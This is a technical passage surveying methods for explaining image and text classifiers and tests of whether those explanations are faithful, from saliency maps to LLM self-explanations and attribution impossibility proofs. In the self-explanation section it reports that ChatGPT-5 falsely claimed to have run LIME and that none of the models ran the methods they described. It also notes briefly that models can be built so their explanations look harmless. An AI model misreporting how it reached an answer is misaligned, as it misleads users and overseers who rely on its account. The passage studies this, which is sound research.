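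Gradient maps of images often look like scattered noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting maps. One variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the maps before averaging them, and another, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Gradients can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Integrated gradients solves this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$ to the actual input:

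$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the score. Gradient times input, a cruder related method, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

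Guided backpropagation changes how the program computes the gradient. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. To find the gradient, the program starts at the output and works back through these units. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each unit, which removes influences that would lower the score. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than gradient maps, but they no longer show the network's actual gradient.

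### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. Because the new networks are trained on images with replaced pixels, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained information that wasn't available in the rest of the image.

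The experiments used three collections of photographs, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels removed and five networks trained for each combination. The controls were a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than random. Without retraining, these three methods had seemed to work because removing their top pixels quickly lowered accuracy. SmoothGrad also did no better than random, although it requires 15 times as many maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all of these methods.

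Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, as in the NormLIME experiment, the retrained networks are not the network that the maps explain. They tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. After fitting a linear model, they deleted features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were deleted. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

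The formula for their data suggests a different explanation. All 16 features share a random disturbance, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to cancel it. As a simpler example, suppose one feature is the signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The model can recover the signal by subtracting the second from the first. The second feature contains no information about the label, but the model relies on it, so deleting it lowers accuracy. In their experiment, a retrained model could cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. The fall in accuracy without retraining may therefore have correctly shown that the original model relied on the deleted features, whereas retraining showed which features a new model would need.

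Song, Cha and Seo (2023) describe another problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed half the pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose which ones. Retrained networks classified 71.0% of the birds correctly when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered grey pixels leave its shape visible. Since lower accuracy counts as a better score, the test favours large connected patches, whether or not they have anything to do with the network.

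They then blurred real attribution maps before the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But one kind of blur improved the score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76, although many of the differences were small. They also give a small example in which a processed map contains no information about the model and still scores better. The label is the result of the first of two coin flips, and the original map points to either flip with equal probability. The processed map always points to the first flip, so the test removes the label every time.

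This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the removed area.

Removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a retrained network could still recognise the class. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes how a later test, ROAD, revealed this problem and replaced retraining with filling in the missing pixels. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also gave better scores to blurred maps, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. The test in the 2026 video paper generates a new version of the input without the content in question. It then compares the effect with that of deleting the same number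 of randomly chosen items, to show how much comes from deletion itself.

### Scrambling the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests explanations by replacing a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. This destroys everything the network has learned, so an explanation that looks the same afterwards can't have depended on what the network learned.

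"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether saliency maps depend on a network's trained weights by comparing the maps before and after the weights are randomized. One test randomizes the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, until the whole network is random. Another randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The networks included Inception v3 for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The paper compares the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including the rank correlation between pixels, computed both with and without the signs of the attributions.

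| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The object's outline remains, but the signs no longer match |
| Guided backpropagation | No change, even with every layer scrambled |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation) | No change, even with every layer scrambled |

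An analyst using guided backpropagation to look for a fault in a network could therefore get the same picture from a good network and from one that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector and found them very similar.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input keep the outline for a simpler reason. Both multiply the input by gradients, so a black background stays at zero and the object stands out, whatever the network does. For example, multiplying the pixel values 0, 0, 5 and 5 by the random gradients −1, 2, 1 and −3 gives 0, 0, 5 and −15. Only the signs and sizes of the object's values can change, and a picture of absolute values hides the signs.

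In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which removed any real connection between pictures and classes. Networks trained on these labels memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new pictures. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so to someone who saw only those maps, the network would seem to have learned to read digits.

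### Criticism of the scrambling test

An earlier version of the main paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Before the main paper appeared, Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients do change when the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The main paper included comparisons with signs, which is why its result for integrated gradients is mixed.

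Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result also depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps then match even if the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which correct maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

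So the output of guided backpropagation sometimes does depend on what a network has learned. The evidence for this is mostly example maps, however, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. For an ordinary photograph of one object, guided backpropagation still can't show an analyst whether the network has learned anything.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues criticise how the test is scored. A method scores higher the more its maps change after scrambling, so a program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

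Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are scrambled. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should have no relevance before or after scrambling. In ResNet-34, which also has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated. This is a good objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same map after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled every layer.

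In a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred ones, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Yet it does no better than random in remove-and-retrain tests and fails scrambling tests. These results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Since networks tend to respond to edges, a map that highlights edges can mark regions that affect the output without showing what a particular network has learned.

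Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages over several noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise in a map. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two fixes.

Even a repaired test can only rule methods out, because sensitivity to the weights is, according to the 2022 review, a necessary but not sufficient condition. For some methods, there are proofs that an explanation can reveal little about the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work on manipulating explanations, and a provider can build a model whose attributions look harmless.

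### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can act as a classifier and then explain its answer when asked. These self-explanations take almost no effort to obtain, but the model generates them as text, and nothing ensures that they match the computation behind the answer. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for instance whether two shops' listings are for the same camera. The classes are "match" and "no match".

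Teofili and colleagues used three models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, in versions from December 2025 to April 2026. Seven of the ten datasets came from existing benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. The other three were new, including one about fictional books and a stress test with 105 fields per record. The models had to score the importance of each field or word and alter the records so that their own answer would change. The researchers tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with ten worked examples.

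The explanations depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings of fields, Kendall's τ was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The correlation between rankings of fields and rankings of the words inside them was also often close to zero.

The study measured faithfulness by deleting the top 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the fields or words, recording the model's F1 score each time, and taking the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means a more faithful explanation. For the counterfactuals, it measured validity, the share of altered records that changed the model's answer. It compared the self-explanations with three methods that compute explanations by querying the model. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records until the answer changes,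 and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary. MINUN looks for the shortest series of edits that changes the answer.

| | Self-explanations | Computed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Validity, fields (higher is better) | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

Every difference between a self-explanation and a computed method was statistically significant. The worked examples usually improved the self-explanations, but they remained worse than the computed methods.

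The comparison somewhat favours the computed methods. The faithfulness score is a deletion test without retraining, and LEMON and CERTA also work by changing parts of the records and querying the model, so they have the same advantage as Value Zeroing. CERTA's validity was exactly 1 on every dataset, which is unsurprising because it keeps changing a record until the answer changes. The low validity of the self-explanations is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on deletion tests. If the edit given in a self-explanation doesn't change the model's answer, the explanation is false.

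The computed rankings also had weaknesses, since CERTA's rankings of fields and of words agreed only weakly, with an average τ of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had arrived at its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb that resembled LIME and added that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 mostly claimed to have run LIME and gave the kernel formula, but in some answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different procedures for different records. None of the three had run an attribution method, since that would have required many more predictions on altered records.

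In their results, Claude's self-explanations scored much worse on faithfulness when its answer was wrong, with a difference of about 0.47 for the plain request. The scoring method may account for some of this gap. If F1 is computed against the true labels, removing the features that caused an error would raise F1, because with two classes changing a wrong answer makes it right. A faithful explanation could therefore get a bad score. This can't account for the whole gap, since the computed methods showed almost no such difference, but a score based on whether the answer changes would be easier to interpret.

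### Using self-explanations to save queries

Computed explanations are expensive for language models because each altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid method, Ellmer, which uses the self-explanations to decide where to look:

1. Ask the model for self-explanations with all three kinds of request.
2. Take the highest-ranked features from each, by default half of the fields or five words.
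3. Keep the features that appear most often across the three lists.
4. If the scores of the chosen features add up to less than 0.5, add more features.
5. Run LEMON, CERTA or MINUN on the chosen features only.

With CERTA, the hybrid and the full method had the same validity, and their faithfulness differed by only 0.01 on average. Across all the experiments, the full methods had a small but significant advantage. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to ten times, while its results section reports ten to a hundred times fewer tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

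Ellmer can correct a self-explanation that gives a field too much weight, because the last step measures the field's effect. It is less likely to find a field that all three self-explanations omit. If a model matched cameras partly by a shop's code in the product title, but its self-explanations always listed only the brand and model number, the search might never test the code. An analyst who suspects a spurious feature can add it to the list by hand or run the full search.

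## Hospital tags in X-rays: finding a fault nobody has named

An analyst can add a feature to the search only after suspecting it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody suspects anything. In their example, an engineer receives a finished network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

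They planted faults of this kind in networks for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they added a text tag or stripes, or blurred the background. For bone age, for example, the tag "MGH" marked X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they used a spurious score. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an image without the planted signal, $x + c$ the same image with it, and $j$ the class that the signal marks. The score is

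$$\mathbb{P}\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

A score of 0.9 means that the tag moves nine in ten images from other classes into the marked class. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as clean.

### Heatmaps with and without the tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods and compared their maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For a faulty network and a tagged image, the ideal map highlights only the tag. These are the results for bone age:

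| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean network's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown signal: faulty and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

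The first row is fairly encouraging, since someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will see it highlighted. But the maps also highlight the tag for networks that don't rely on it, as the second row shows. On dog breeds, the gradient maps of clean networks were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of faulty networks (0.71). Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

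Some of these false alarms may be partly true. When the spurious score is below 0.1, the tag rarely changes the label, but it may still shift the probabilities. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a possible case of this in audio, from a test that planted coughs in the training recordings of a classifier of emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an area under the curve of 0.92, but the explanation for a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some weight. That classifier's training data probably contained very few coughs, so an unexpected one may have affected its output.

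In the third row, a high value is bad because it means that the faulty network's maps look normal. By that standard only guided backpropagation clearly fails, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because an engineer with one network has no clean copy to compare it with, and two clean networks may have different maps anyway. An untagged image also has no tag for a map to highlight. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a planted patch had taught a network a bad rule for recognising sheep. Grad-CAM could not show the patch on a misclassified test image that didn't contain it, so the study traced the error to pixels in the training images.

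Blur defeated the methods even when the signal was known. Similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age.

The study didn't test LIME. LIME measures how a prediction changes when a patch is removed, so it might give fewer false alarms for a tag that a network ignores. It would still have the same difficulty with untagged images, and probably with blur, which resembles the sepia tint in photographs that no list of patches can explain.

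### Two hundred people, half of them warned

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group was told about possible spurious signals and the other was not. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings were:

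| | Not warned, clean model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, clean model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. TCAV had an advantage here because it can test the tag only after somebody has chosen it as a concept.

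The explanations helped people without a warning a little. These people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions made people equally doubtful about the clean model. The medians are also rather coarse. People who had a warning but no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the clean one.

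### A classifier in place of the reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean network.

For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

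The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier is good enough, its average loss in bits is about

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead:

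| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the heatmaps revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even for images from unrelated classes without the planted signal, although people looking at these heatmaps would see nothing wrong.

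Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the 2022 similarity measures. In their test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Their own score separated the two clearly, with 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for perfect heatmaps. This is a serious weakness of the known-signal measure on these toy images, but it may matter less for X-rays and photographs, since Adebayo's team found that unrelated natural images had a similarity below 0.005.

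The two studies use "unknown" differently. The second classifier isn't given the stripe's location, but it is trained on 140 networks already labelled as faulty or clean, and the faulty ones all have the same fault it will be tested on. The engineer with the arthritis network has one network and no labels. So the reply shows that the information exists, which is useful to people who design explanation methods, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to find the tag.

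### What happens to the confusion matrix

Class scores can fail to show that a network relies on the tag, just as they failed to show reliance on "digest". In an invented test set of 1,000 hand X-rays from the same hospital, 200 are from children before puberty, and all 200 have the tag. A network that relies on the tag may classify every image correctly.

The engineer can expose the fault by pasting the tag onto the other 800 images. If the prediction changes to "pre-puberty" for 720 of them, the spurious score is 720 / 800 = 0.90. For a network without the fault, the prediction might change for 24 images, giving a score of 0.03. The test takes one extra run of the classifier and a count of the changed predictions, with no heatmap to interpret.

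A test set in which half of each class has the tag would also work. The network might then classify these numbers correctly:

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-puberty** | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **Other ages** | 40 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

Overall accuracy falls to 60%, and precision for "pre-puberty" falls to 160 / 520, or about 31%. The ordinary confusion matrix shows that too many images are assigned to that class, and splitting the matrix by the tag shows which ones.

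*RoentMod* (2025) applies the same idea to signs of disease. It uses an image generator to add one finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to a normal chest X-ray, and measures how a classifier's predictions for other findings change. All the classifiers tested reacted to findings they should have ignored. In one classifier, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because some diseases tend to occur together and a generator may change more of the image than intended.

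All of these edits require somebody to think of the tag or the finding first, but testing on labelled images from another hospital does not. In the example, recall for "pre-puberty" on untagged images would be 60%, so the engineer would learn that something is wrong but not what the fault is.

### Three hospitals and a new warning sign

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran such a test with real hospitals. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network found only about one of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), although it had found 42% at the NIH. The network still ranked edema cases well above others, but it missed nearly all of them because the threshold chosen at the NIH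 was far too high for Stanford. This failure was immediately visible in the recall for each class but would not have shown up in a heatmap.

They then tested whether they could use heatmaps to flag individual errors. Their measure, enrichment, is the share of the attribution that falls inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A low value would suggest that the network is relying on areas outside the chest.

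For each finding that a network reported, they compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold. The figures below are for the convolutional network. They give the chance that a correct report scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is useless:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
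| Enrichment, LIME | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

Confidence is only a modest warning sign of error, but it did better than Grad-CAM enrichment at every site. Adding enrichment to an error detector fitted at the NIH made it worse in Hanoi, because concentrated maps, which the detector had learned to treat as a weak sign of error, were a sign of correct predictions there. Chapagai and colleagues rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment, for both networks and at all three sites.

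The likely reason is that a network can base its prediction on the lung and still be wrong. Enrichment is therefore a poor detector of ordinary errors, but it should be better at detecting when a network relies on a tag in the corner. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reports had an enrichment below 1, so that kind of fault was probably rare. The study also had no human readers, who might notice things in a heatmap that a single number leaves out.

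### Errors in groups that somebody has labelled

Some shortcuts are inside the chest, such as the drains doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to recognise the drain and miss the patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An average over all patients would hide the weaker result, which is the one that matters for diagnosis.

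In Pedersen and colleagues' own test of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. But a program had labelled the drains in images of patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors usually make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap may be larger.

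*SpurLens* (2025) automates this comparison for multimodal language models. An object detector ranks images by how clearly each suspected cue appears, and the method compares the model's accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. As with the insurer's phone claims, a gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show what caused it.

### Errors in groups that nobody has labelled

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering program to form the groups. The classifier detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The program describes each image by the classifier's prediction and by features from CLIP, a general image model, then groups similar images. The clustering works without labels, but measuring the classifier's accuracy in each group requires them.

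The program found 15 groups among 22,281 test images. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 in groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and other diseases. Recall ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 in the groups based on recorded information.

The method itself partly causes these wider gaps. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier called nearly every image positive, so it correctly labeled 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Any program that groups images by prediction will tend to produce such a group, whether or not the classifier uses a shortcut.

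When Bissoto and colleagues looked through the images in the second-worst group, they noticed that many showed pacemakers. They retrained the classifier to do better on this group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on sick and healthy patients) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain of that size could be chance.

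They also added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the X-rays, both more often for sick patients. Without being told about either, the program separated images with the tag, the lines, both and neither. This is probably the closest anyone in these studies came to finding the engineer's tag. However, the tag and lines were equally common among sick and healthy patients in the test set. In an ordinary test set, few images would have a tag that contradicts the diagnosis. The program might still group the tagged images, but the classifier would do well on them, so nobody would have a reason to look.

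*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by where in the picture a shortcut seems to act, and reports each group's error rate. In one group of face photographs, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine showed men and eight showed blond people. The study displays only the two worst of eight groups, so the example shows what kind of fault the method can find but doesn't indicate how common such faults are.

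Another way to form groups is to cluster the explanations, as SpRAy did for the horse photographs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to skin photographs. Clustering heatmaps revealed a black circle left by microscopes, which is always in the same place, but not the rulers that doctors lay beside a lesion at any angle. Clustering relevance scores from inside the network did reveal the rulers. An unusual cluster may also reflect a rare but valid reason for a diagnosis, so an expert has to judge each one. A very common artefact, such as a timestamp planted on many images, may not stand out as unusual.

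### Generating suspects and testing them

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine the search for suspects with direct tests. They studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program. One pattern might be "the second sentence contains a negation".
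2. The programs run on the training data, and only patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data stay in.
3. For each pattern, the method looks at the examples where the pattern and the true label disagree. If sentences with a negation often get the answer "contradiction" when there is none, and more often than sentences without a negation do, the classifier may be using it.
4. A language model rewrites the sentences to remove the pattern but keep their relationship, and the method measures how far the classifier's probability falls.

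The third step uses the same table of tagged and untagged X-rays, restricted to the cells where a shortcut would cause errors. The fourth step is the editing test. Of ten patterns that passed the second step, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models. One pattern multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the data, but neither classifier relied on it, so a strong correlation in the training data does not prove that a model relies on the pattern.

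The method found shortcuts that researchers already knew about, such as negation and words shared between the sentences, although nobody had specified them in advance. Using the confirmed patterns in training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test designed so that such shortcuts fail, from about 52% to 65%. This gain is better evidence than the edits alone, because HANS comes from another source.

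In a manual check, 6 of 100 edits did not keep the correct label. When several patterns occur in one sentence, the method removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that the search covers only patterns that a short program can detect. A classifier that relies on a writer's style or on the topic of a text could pass every test.

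## Proofs of when an explanation says little about the model

A mathematical proof can cover every model of a certain kind, including models nobody has trained, whereas tests cover only the faults somebody thought to test for. Researchers have used such proofs to find out how much even a correctly computed explanation can reveal about a model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict how a model behaves when its input changes can be no better than random guessing.

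### Two models with the same attribution

An invented example with a single feature illustrates most of the argument. A lender scores applicants by income alone, measured as the share of past applicants who earned less. A value of 0.7 means that an applicant earned more than 70% of past applicants. On this scale, past applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The lender has two candidate models. The straight model's output is simply the income value. The peaked model's output rises in a straight line from 0.1 at the lowest income to 0.9 at an income of 0.6, then falls in a straight line to 0.1 at the highest. For an applicant with an income of 0.7, they compare as follows:

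| | Straight model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for this applicant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average output over past applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of income | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output if her income rises to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Output if her income falls to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With one feature, the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output. If the lender approves scores of 0.75 and above, it refuses this applicant under either model. Under the straight model she could get the loan by earning more, but under the peaked model a higher income would lower her score. Nobody can tell from the SHAP value of 0.2 which model the lender uses, even if they also know the prediction and the average.

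### The proof for any number of features

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model of the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, with one function for each feature, the attribution for feature $j$ is the one the method would give to $f_j$ alone.

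For such a sum, the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big].$$

The marginal version of SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which replaces the average with the output at a single baseline input.

The formula depends on $f_j$ only through its value at the input and its average. The proof therefore replaces $f_1$ with another function that has the same value there and the same average but moves in the opposite direction near the input, as the peaked model does. Every feature's attribution stays the same.

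Now suppose that a reader has some rule for deciding from the attributions whether the output rises with feature 1. The rule may be as complicated as the reader likes and may include a coin toss. Since both models have the same attributions, the rule gives the answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling one with probability $1 - p$. If sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst success rates over all rising and all falling models, then

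$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1 .$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and says "rises" with probability $p$ gets a total of exactly 1, so no rule beats guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finding spurious features and to recourse, where an applicant wants to know which change would reverse a decision.

The model class has to be rich enough to contain both functions, which isn't a demanding condition. A neural network needs only two ReLU units to reproduce the peaked model:

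$$g(x) = 0.1 + \tfrac{4}{3}\max(0, x) - \tfrac{10}{3}\max(0, x - 0.6).$$

The theorem doesn't cover linear models because they are not rich enough. Their SHAP values are $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so a reader who knows the applicant's value and the average can calculate the weight $w_j$ from the SHAP value, unless $x_j = \mathbb{E}[X_j]$. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or the conditional version of SHAP, but this doesn't prove that either method works.

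### Asking the model directly

An analyst who can run the lender's model can tell the two candidates apart much more simply by changing the income to 0.8 and looking at the output. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts first state exactly what they want to know and then evaluate the model on inputs whose outputs give the answer.

Some questions need many evaluations of the model, such as what share of small changes to an application raise the score. If the analyst tries $n$ random changes, the observed share is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 changes, the estimate is within five percentage points of the truth at least 98% of the time. With 20,000, four times LIME's default for text, it is within one point at least 96% of the time. Running 20,000 evaluations takes little compute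 for a model that scores a table of applicants in seconds, but a lot for a large language model.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for a well-defined task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. This makes sense because SHAP and LIME also run the model many times, but then average the outputs into a summary that may not answer the analyst's question.

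As with the phone claims and the hospital tag, somebody has to suspect a feature before testing it this way. Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant doesn't have. She gets one decision and one explanation. The second group of proofs deals with this situation.

### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

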